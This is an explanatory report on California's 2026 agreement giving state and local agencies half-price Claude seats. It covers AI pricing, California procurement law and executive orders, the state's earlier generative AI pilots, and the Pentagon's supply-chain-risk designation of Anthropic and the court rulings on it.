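# California's 2026 agreement with Anthropic for half-price Claude in state and local government

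## The agreement in brief and the background to it

On Monday 29 June 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic that lets every state agency, city and county in California buy Claude, the company's AI assistant, at half the normal price per seat (one named user's license). Anthropic also promised free staff training and technical help from its own developers, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). Much of the attention the deal received came from its timing. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, after the company ruled out military use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States and for weapons that operate with no human oversight. Now the country's most populous state was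 offering Claude to its whole government. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* both put this contrast near the top.

Newsom's office called the partnership the first of its kind, which is true only in that Claude was the first AI tool for general office work that California offered to all its agencies. Maryland had announced a similar deal with Anthropic a year earlier, as StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price* pointed out, and the federal government had got a far lower price in August 2025.

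### The parties

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops AI models called Claude and an assistant of the same name built on them. A user types a request or supplies a document, and Claude replies with text such as a draft letter, computer code, a summary of a long report or an analysis of a spreadsheet. Newsom's office said it expected state workers to use Claude mainly for drafting, summarizing and analysis.

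The other party to the agreement is the administration of Newsom, a Democrat who has governed California since 2019. According to The Next Web, he is widely expected to run for president in 2028 and presents California's approach to AI, rapid adoption with safeguards, as a contrast to the Trump administration's. His possible candidacy gives the governor's office a reason to describe the agreement favorably, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to do the same.

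Two state departments are relevant to the purchasing. The California Department of Technology (CDT) negotiates technology contracts for the state and runs the online portal through which agencies can order Claude. Its director, Chris Given, is also the state's chief information officer. The Department of General Services is the state's general purchasing department and has long run shared contracts for everything from office supplies to vehicles. Both belong to the Government Operations Agency, a cabinet-level body whose secretary, Nick Maduros, endorsed the deal, as did Given.

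### How companies sell AI assistants to organizations

Business software companies have long charged by the seat, a fixed monthly or yearly fee for each named user. It makes little difference to the seller whether that person uses the program once a week or all day. This pricing suits AI assistants badly because every request takes computing power, which costs the seller money. AI companies measure the work in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Summarizing a 300-page document uses many thousands of tokens, far more than improving the opening line of an email.

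A seller can charge a higher seat fee that includes an allowance of usage, or it can charge a low seat fee for access alone and bill for tokens separately. Anthropic used to sell the first kind of plan to large organizations and has moved to the second. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, reported the change in April 2026, two months before the California announcement, and wrote that existing customers would move to the new plan as they renewed their contracts.

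The seat fee for Enterprise, Anthropic's current plan for large organizations, covers access to Claude on the web, desktop computers and phones, along with Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks. The fee includes no usage. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains that the company bills every token separately at its standard API rates, the per-token prices it charges programmers who connect their own software to its models. Some customers buy credits in advance, and their staff can't use Claude once the credits run out. Others are invoiced monthly for what their staff used. In both cases an administrator can cap spending for the whole organization or for a single person. A user who hits the cap has to wait until someone raises it or, on the invoiced plan, until the next billing period begins.

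Newsom's office described the California discount as "per seat", so what the state saves depends on how much of its bill is seat fees and how much is usage. *Claude Code Team Pricing*, by the software vendor Morph, gave the list price of an Enterprise seat as $20 a month in November 2026, and cited Anthropic's figure of about $13 in average Claude Code usage per programmer per active day. At those rates, a programmer who uses the tool on 20 days in a month runs up about $260 in usage, and halving the seat fee saves $10 out of $280, or less than 4 percent. For a clerk who wants a few short summaries a week, usage might come to a dollar or two, and halving the seat fee would then cut the bill nearly in half.

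The list price is what a customer pays without bargaining. Anthropic sells Enterprise plans online to organizations that want at least 20 seats, and through its sales staff to those that want at least 50. The ordinary seat price is the same either way, according to *What is the Enterprise plan?*, and the company reserves the right to change its prices and plans. A government with hundreds of thousands of employees can usually negotiate a lower price. In the most extreme case, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central buyer, announced in August 2025 that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government for a nominal $1 (GSA 2025). A seller may accept such a price to get its product into daily use, in the hope that the customer will later renew on ordinary terms. Half price looks like a smaller concession next to the $1 offer, though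 the two offers have different terms, which limits the comparison.

### How a statewide contract works

A department that buys software on its own has to write down what it needs, seek offers, compare them, negotiate terms and have its lawyers check the result. If every department did this for the same product, the state would pay for the same work many times and each department would bargain as a small customer. Under a statewide contract, one department does most of this work. It negotiates the price and legal terms with the supplier and publishes them with instructions for buyers. Any department can then order the product under those terms and pay its own bill.

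California calls such a contract a leveraged procurement agreement because it uses the state's combined buying power as leverage. State law allows almost any public body in California, including cities, counties, school districts and the public universities, to buy through these contracts without further competitive bidding, according to the California Department of General Services' *Leveraged Procurement Agreements*. The State Contracting Manual, in a 2019 chapter also titled *Leveraged Procurement Agreements*, requires state departments to obtain the full contract, confirm that it includes the product they want, and check that the price on their order is no higher than the contract price. Some contracts set a maximum price and let departments negotiate a lower one, while others fix the price. The ordinary laws on state contracting still apply in both cases.

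The California Department of General Services' *Statewide Contracts* explains that most contracts in the department's main program are mandatory for state departments, so a department that needs a certain kind of office equipment, for example, has to buy it through those contracts. The manual treats other leveraged agreements as optional unless the state marks them mandatory.

Claude comes under a newer California Department of Technology (CDT) program, Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS), which consists of pre-negotiated contracts for AI tools that help with general office work. CDT notified all state departments of the contracts on the day of Newsom's announcement, in *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). Under CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, state and local bodies "may utilize" the contracts,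 and each body that chooses to use them submits its own order form.

Tiffany Angulo, the deputy director in charge of technology purchasing at the California Department of Technology, argued in the department's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) that a single agreement saves time and money and spares departments a long procurement process. The time savings are plausible, since a department that orders under a finished contract skips the negotiation. Whether the agreement saves money is harder to judge in advance, because total spending depends on how many seats departments order and how heavily their staff use them.

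"Access for every agency" therefore means that every agency can buy Claude under the agreement. A department that sends no order receives no seats under the agreement and owes nothing, and the announcement alone doesn't show how many departments will order. A department that uses Claude may not have bought it through the agreement, since the Department of Motor Vehicles and several others were already using it before 29 June, in what The Next Web called a patchwork of individual agency experiments.

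### What a governor's order can bind

CDT says the SITeS contracts carry out an executive order that Newsom signed in July 2025, and Newsom's office ties the agreement to several such orders. Executive orders have considerable force within the executive branch but little outside it.

California's attorney general set out the limits on executive orders in a 1980 opinion, which the office's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992) quoted at length while answering a question about open meetings. According to the 1980 opinion, an executive order is a formal written directive that guides the governor's subordinate officers in enforcing the law. The governor's authority to issue orders comes from the state constitution, which grants the supreme executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the governor does not need a specific statute behind each order. But the constitution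 also separates the executive from the legislature and the courts, so a governor cannot use an order to amend a law or qualify how it operates.

When the state buys AI, Newsom can therefore tell the departments under his authority to negotiate contracts, vet products and train staff, but he cannot waive the contracting laws or create a budget that the legislature has not approved. In the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), for example, Newsom told the Government Operations Agency and its departments to help employees get access to vetted AI tools, but "in accordance with procedures specified in the Budget Act of 2025", which the legislature had passed.

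Local governments answer to their own elected councils and boards, and Newsom's wording reflects this. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-30-25* (2025), the July 2025 order behind the SITeS contracts, provides that agencies "subject to my authority shall" assist with a fellowship program for state staff, while all other public entities "are requested to". The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), Newsom's first on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), does not authorize local governments to spend state funds on the technology. A city that wants Claude has to find the money elsewhere unless another law provides it.

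CDT drew the same boundary in its rules for SITeS buyers. Departments, boards and commissions under the governor's direct authority must assess the risks of a planned use of generative AI before they buy. CDT only encourages other state bodies and local governments to do so. The discount is therefore open to bodies that the governor can't impose conditions on, and a county can get it without following the state's risk procedure.

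### The size of the state workforce

California had 245,912 active state employees in June 2026, 227,686 of them full-time, according to the California State Controller's Office's *State Employee Demographics*. That count excludes the California State University. The office's *Controller Malia M. Cohen Publishes 2025 Payroll Data for State Government* (2026) lists 267,745 employees in 158 state departments for all of 2025. This figure is probably higher because an annual total includes people who joined or left during the year. The 2025 data separately list the university's 113,967 employees and 19,035 in the 47 superior courts that reported.

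In August 2026 the California Governor's Office (2026) described Claude as the first AI productivity tool "available to all state employees". For most of those roughly 246,000 people, access under the agreement depends on a department ordering them a seat. Many, such as prison guards and highway patrol officers, spend much of their working day away from a desk. If the state bought a seat for every employee at the $20 monthly list price that Morph reported, the seats would cost about $59 million a year, or about $29.5 million at half price. Usage and seats for city and county employees would cost extra.

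## 2023 to 2025: how California began buying generative AI

California spent almost three years writing rules and running small trials before it offered Claude to every agency under one contract. The work began on 6 September 2023, when Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23. The State of California's *Executive order* gives the full text, which consists largely of deadlines. Departments had 60 days to report on the most promising uses and the risks of generative AI. They had until January 2024 to issue purchasing guidelines, until March 2024 to set up sandboxes (isolated environments for testing software), and until January 2025 to update the state's contract terms.

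Newsom wanted the state to buy generative AI as well as guard against its risks. His order required departments under his authority to look for ways the technology could improve government services and, by July 2024, to consider pilot projects, though they didn't have to run any. Their purchases were supposed to follow guidelines that did not yet exist. The most cautious part of the order covered high-risk uses, such as decisions that affect a person's access to essential goods and services. Each department had to put a senior manager in charge of listing any such uses it already had.

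The report on uses and risks came out in November 2023 and the guidelines in March 2024, about two months late, according to the dates in the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*.

### The purchasing guidelines

The California Department of Technology's *State of California GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024) set out what a department had to do to buy an AI assistant in the spring of 2024. The department's executives and purchasing staff first had to take training. The department had to identify a business need, research the market, and then issue a written solicitation for a purchase of any size, because the guidelines banned purchasing methods that skip this step. Each bidder filled in a form disclosing any generative AI in its offer. The department's chief information officer evaluated the risks and consulted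 the Department of Technology, which wrote an assessment for the purchasing file and helped decide which special terms the contract needed. The department had to test the product before staff could use it in their work.

These steps applied even to orders under the leveraged procurement agreements that the Department of General Services had already negotiated. A department using one of these agreements still didn't have to negotiate the price, but it now had to go through a review.

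The guidelines also covered incidental purchases, their term for buying something else from a supplier that uses generative AI for part of the job. For example, a firm hired to run a public awareness campaign might produce some of the images with AI. The chief information officer had to evaluate the risk of these purchases too. Any contract amendment that changed the underlying AI technology had to go back to CDT, which was awkward for products whose makers release new models every few months.

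State officials expected departments to need help with the guidelines. One official told StateScoop that department leaders would have ample opportunity to hear from experts about the guidelines' intent and how to work within them (Fox-Sowell, 2024).

The California Department of Technology (CDT) soon relaxed the consultation requirement. Under its *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024), departments had to consult CDT about every generative AI purchase only until 1 July 2024. After that, they used a standard risk assessment, form SIMM 5305-F, to rate each planned use as low, moderate or high risk, and consulted CDT only if the rating was moderate or high. A department that wanted help drafting routine letters could therefore rate the use as low risk and go ahead without consulting CDT, though it still had to go through the solicitation and complete the paperwork.

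The 2024 guidelines were interim. Fuller policies took effect on 20 February 2025 with *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) from the California Department of Technology (CDT). CDT added generative AI terms to the state's general provisions for technology contracts, so that departments had standard language to start from. It also revised the risk assessment, retired a separate reporting form and narrowed the disclosure rule. In 2024 every solicitation had to ask bidders about generative AI, but the 2025 rule applies only to technology and telecommunications purchases where AI is part of what the state is buying or materially affects the contract's risk, function or performance.

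### Pilots at one dollar each

While CDT and its partner departments worked on the guidelines, the state started testing AI products through a faster purchasing method called the Request for Innovative Ideas, or RFI2. Under RFI2, a department describes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions, rather than describing the product it wants as it would in an ordinary solicitation. Newsom created the method by executive order in his first week in office in 2019. The state first used it to look for help with wildfires, which led to a network of monitoring cameras that was running in time for the 2020 fire season, according to Executive Order N-30-25. The California Office of Data and Innovation (2025), which advises other departments on technology, wrote that the state chose RFI2 for its generative AI trials because it allows low-risk building and testing and makes companies compete.

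The Department of General Services planned to release five AI solicitations in stages from 4 January 2024, according to a notice on the bidding website BidNet Direct. This method is fast once the problem has been defined, but the participating departments had already worked for several months on their problem statements, according to the California Government Operations Agency's release on the solicitations (2024).

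In May 2024 the state signed agreements with five companies: Accenture, Deloitte, Ignyte Group, INRIX and SymSoft Solutions. It paid each company $1 for a planned six-month test in a CDT sandbox, so the companies carried most of the cost in the hope of a contract. The California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024) lists the problems the tests were meant to address. The transportation department, Caltrans, wanted to reduce highway congestion and find places where pedestrians and cyclists were at risk. The public health department wanted inspectors of health care facilities to document their findings faster. The state's health and human services agency wanted to give people with limited English better access to information about benefits, and the Department of Tax and Fee Administration wanted to answer taxpayers' questions more quickly. For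 four of the problems, the state was interested in more than one possible solution and tested two companies' products side by side. The tests used real but publicly available data, which kept confidential records out of the sandbox.

Three of these trials led to contracts on 29 April 2025, two at Caltrans and one at the tax department, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025). The Caltrans contracts went to Accenture, which used OpenAI technology supplied through Microsoft, and to Deloitte, which used Google's Gemini. The tax department chose SymSoft's Axyom Assist, which runs on Claude. The tool searches more than 16,000 pages of reference material to help staff answer taxpayers by phone and live chat. The department normally moves about 280 extra employees to its call center in peak filing periods, and it hoped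 faster answers would reduce the need for this. The governor's office said the pilot had shortened the average inquiry but gave no figure.

California was therefore already buying Claude indirectly 14 months before the half-price agreement, through a software company that had built a product on it. Nick Maduros, who endorsed the 2026 agreement as secretary of the Government Operations Agency, directed the tax department when its trial was announced.

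Almost 16 months passed between the first planned solicitations and the three contracts. That is a long time in AI, though it may be quick for custom government software. The other two problems, language access and health inspections, were not part of the April announcement. By then, a second round was under way. The State of California's *California advances GenAI projects to streamline state work* describes the three projects in that round, which were meant to track local housing plans, improve recession forecasts and summarize the information budget staff need to analyze bills. Companies had up to six weeks to respond, and the state again offered $1 for a test.

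RFI2 suits a department with an unusual problem and no obvious product to solve it. An office that wants help summarizing documents can buy a finished assistant, so it has less reason to write a problem statement and run a six-month trial. By April 2025, the state was offering departments one such assistant, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, at no cost for a pilot period, and CDT was preparing to test the state's own digital assistant in eight departments. But the state had no central contract for buying assistants at scale.

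### The 2025 efficiency order

On 15 July 2025, Newsom signed Executive Order N-30-25, which dealt with government efficiency in general. Much of it concerned hiring, ideas from state employees and a fellowship program. The same day, he launched the California Breakthrough Project, a group of technology leaders who would help guide the work, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom advances government effectiveness and efficiency with new executive order* (2025).

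In the one sentence relevant to the Anthropic agreement, the California Governor's Office instructed CDT to find ways to simplify the approval and purchase of technology, develop shared contracts that would reduce costs, and "establish an enterprise marketplace for business tools, including tools utilizing artificial ...". The Government Operations Agency had to report on progress by 15 August, a month later. Newsom named no company or product and set no price target.

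The 2023 order was mainly about whether and how departments could use generative AI safely. In 2025 the concern was the time and money departments spent buying technology of any kind. Newsom suggested in the preamble that the state could extend the approval process developed for AI projects to other technology projects. He left the earlier safeguards in place, so CDT had to make buying easier while keeping the risk assessments.

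Some of this had begun before Newsom signed the order. Two weeks earlier, CDT had opened the Private Cloud Marketplace, an online store for state departments.

### Buying an assistant in July 2025

On 29 July 2025, the California Department of Technology (CDT) sent its customers *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools*, also known as Tech Alert 25-05. The guide covered off-the-shelf assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Departments could buy them through a cloud contract, through the new marketplace, or directly from a vendor or reseller.

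CDT had cloud contracts with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. It had renegotiated them so that departments could add AI products in the same way as any other cloud service. A department that used AWS might get access to Claude this way, and this was probably the easiest route for a department with its own programmers. Unlike a seat in Anthropic's own assistant, a model from a cloud provider has to be connected to a program before staff can use it. Departments were also limited to what their provider offered, and CDT was still revising the contracts to allow more AI products.

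The Private Cloud Marketplace was meant to require the least paperwork. The California Department of Technology (CDT) checked each product against state policy before listing it, so a department could order without completing a risk assessment or any other state form. But when the store opened on 30 June, CDT's *Private Cloud Marketplace* (2025) described generative AI products as coming "soon", and a month later the choice was still limited. A department that wanted another product could ask CDT to review it, but had to wait for the answer.

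If neither route had the right product, the department could sign its own contract with the vendor or a reseller. This offered the widest choice but took the most work, because the department had to follow all the regular AI purchasing rules, submit the 5305-F risk assessment and get the supplier to accept the state's cloud and AI terms. Another department that later wanted the same assistant might have to repeat the process. Some products were available through the Software Licensing Program, a set of existing state agreements with software suppliers. CDT named Google, Microsoft and Adobe among the companies whose AI products departments could buy there, but the Department of General Services was still working out exactly which products the agreements covered.

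Departments still had to deal with the unions whichever of these routes they used. CDT reminded them to work with their labor relations staff and meet any duty to notify or bargain with unions before introducing a tool, which could take time even when the purchase was simple. When the governor's office announced the April contracts, Susan Rodriguez, chief negotiator of SEIU Local 1000, a state employees' union, said the union wanted workers to have a real voice in how the state developed and used such tools.

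Local governments bought AI through their own procedures. On 1 August 2025, three days after CDT's guide, a three-year contract between Orange County and Anthropic for "Claude 3 AI Software Licenses" took effect. Govly's *Claude 3 AI Software Licenses*, a contract-tracking site's copy of the county's listing, gives the value as $72,000. The contact address belongs to the county sheriff's department, which suggests that the licenses were for its staff. The contract was sole-source, so the county bought from Anthropic without seeking competing offers. The listing doesn't give the number of licenses, so the price per person can't be compared with the half-price seats of 2026. Before the state agreement, a local body like Orange County made its own contract with Anthropic, and such a small purchase gave it little bargaining power.

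### The plan for central contracts

CDT told departments in the July guide that it wanted to replace much of this work with central contracts. It would negotiate directly with AI companies, as it already did with cloud providers, and departments could then buy assistants "with just a purchase order". It gave no date, and in one passage it said it was still exploring the idea.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) opened the resulting SITeS contracts to buyers 11 months later. Its notice on how to use them named Executive Order N-30-25 as their basis and repeated the order's aims almost point by point. By then Newsom had also signed a separate order on AI contracting, which the California Governor's Office announced in March in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026).

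CDT designed the new contracts for low-risk office work, which it had exempted from mandatory consultation in July 2024. Departments under the governor's authority still need slightly more than "just a purchase order" because of the risk assessment.

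## 2026: the Pentagon's security-risk label and the court cases

While CDT was preparing its central contracts, Anthropic got into a dispute with the Department of Defense over how the military could use Claude. (The Trump administration and the court papers call it the Department of War.) Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California described the events in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled for Anthropic on most points, but the two sides agreed on nearly all of the basic facts.

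### The contract talks

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans, which existed only in the contract. Despite the bans, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

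In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between December and early March. He argued that a promise to stay within the law wasn't enough, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to make lethal decisions without a human. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

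The Pentagon refused any restriction beyond the law. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

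Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is essential to national security. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was indispensable.

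### The label and the OpenAI agreement

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The following afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days, civilian agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began dropping Claude.

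OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company had lost, and Lin did not examine the agreement's terms. Some OpenAI and Google employees took Anthropic's side in court, filing a brief in their personal capacities. The brief is listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

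The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after Hegseth's announcement. Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Michael was mainly concerned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had violated one of the company's limits on use. He also accused Anthropic of wanting to approve operational decisions and of becoming increasingly hostile in the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

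The Pentagon had never before applied such a designation to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made two designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that he had relied on two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

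Section 3252 grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. It covers the Pentagon's purchases for national security systems, such as computer systems used in intelligence work, military command or weapons. The Pentagon can exclude a company from supplying these systems as a contractor or subcontractor. As the Northern District of California noted, the Pentagon can't use section 3252 to stop other federal agencies from buying from the company. It also can't make defense contractors cut ties with the company when their work has nothing to do with these systems.

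Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It could shut a supplier out of all federal contracts, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. Hegseth used it more narrowly. The D.C. Circuit described his decision as excluding Claude from his own department's supply chain, which includes contractors who build Claude into the department's systems. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to defense contracts.

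Both laws cover federal purchasing and bind federal agencies and their suppliers, so neither restricts what a state buys for its own use. When a California department buys Claude to summarize reports, it is acting as neither. A public body that does contract work for the Pentagon, such as a university research laboratory, might have to avoid using Claude for that work, but it could still use Claude elsewhere.

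Hegseth's post on X was potentially a bigger problem because its ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, read literally, would have covered a university with a single military contract, whatever it used Claude for. Anthropic objected from the start that the law gave him no such power. According to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), the company argued that a section 3252 designation could apply only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The government eventually conceded in court that the ban had no basis in statute.

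### Where the cases stood on 29 June 2026

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One, in Lin's court in California, challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's post. The other had to be filed separately because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. By then, more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the label, and the company estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

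On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked all three measures before her while the case continued. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by ordinary lawful means (Lin, 2026). The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit then put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

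The section 4713 designation stayed in force, and after the injunction the law firm A&O Shearman warned contractors that they still had obligations under it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. According to the radio station WFMD, the judges weighed the limited financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, and they agreed to decide the case quickly.

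The court heard oral argument on 19 May. In early June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On 24 June the judges combined Anthropic's two petitions and asked for further written arguments, the first due on 6 July, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

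When Newsom announced the half-price agreement on 29 June, Lin's injunction was blocking the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation was in force and awaiting a ruling. The Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its supply chain, but it could not enforce the wider boycott that Hegseth had announced. Some press accounts missed the distinction between the two designations. Newsday, for instance, carried an article on Newsom's March contracting order, which lets California review such labels itself. The article said a judge had issued an injunction "to block the designation", though the injunction blocked only one of the two.

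### The reported limit on Anthropic's newest models

The Washington Examiner wrote in its report on the California agreement that the Trump administration had also moved to restrict the rollout of Anthropic's most advanced models. It is unclear what this restriction involved. It would have needed a different legal basis from the designations, because sections 3252 and 4713 cover purchases by the government and its contractors and do not give the Pentagon general control over which models a company releases.

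According to the court record, Anthropic announced Mythos, an advanced model for defensive cybersecurity work, on 7 April. Anthropic briefed senior federal officials before it let anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials on 17 April. Around the same time, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos and that the White House budget office was setting up procedures for other agencies to use it. The Northern District of California recounted these events without mentioning any federal limit on the model's release. That doesn't rule out a later restriction or one on a different model, but in the spring at least part of the government was trying to get more access to Anthropic's newest technology.

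### The August ruling in California

On 27 August Lin gave her final decision on the section 3252 designation and the two social media announcements. The government argued that the case was about a contract, not speech. It said Anthropic had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, and the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly. It also argued that officials had kept negotiating after Anthropic went public, which they would have been unlikely to do if they wanted to punish it for speaking.

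The government had changed its argument about the risk. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that a model doesn't change once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems, and that the company can't alter it or switch it off. To change anything, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before use. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version to reflect its own moral views, and that the tampering would be hard to detect because AI models are opaque. It said courts should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about such dangers.

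Lin rejected these arguments and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on what officials had written at the time. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited its public statements as a reason the risk had grown. The two bans had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern in that time. Lin thought the continuing negotiations suggested that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and might then have quietly reached a deal with it.

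The Northern District of California also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Hegseth also had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but Lin found no sign that he had done either. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead. The court also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin thought this mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company had a back door into Claude.

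Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against some agencies that had taken no final action. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The day after the decision, Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over some lawful uses. This is a reasonable concern, but a buyer can normally address it by choosing another supplier. The government answered that Claude could still reach the Pentagon through other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael hadn't mentioned this problem in his memo and that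 ordinary contracting rules already provide ways to exclude subcontractors.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Meanwhile, the government told the D.C. Circuit that Lin's decision didn't help Anthropic there because the two designations were separate actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

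### The September ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Much of the case concerned the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. It covers a supplier that might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product in order to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so the definition should apply only to suppliers with ill intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority disagreed. Katsas relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, concluding that to "manipulate" can simply mean to operate or control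 something skillfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive or secrecy, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

On this reading, a supplier that is able and willing to stop the military from using its product in certain ways can be a supply-chain risk, even if it is open about its terms and has respectable reasons for them. The majority also thought courts should give the Pentagon more deference on national security. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion about Claude.

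The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. It held that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarizes this holding.

Henderson reached the opposite conclusion from the same definition. In her view, Congress passed the law to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system. She objected that under the majority's "sterilized definition" a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief for Anthropic, warned that the ruling could expose other suppliers to the same treatment over ordinary license terms. Software licenses commonly restrict what customers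 may do, so the concern extends beyond AI companies, though an agency would still have to make a formal finding of risk before excluding a supplier.

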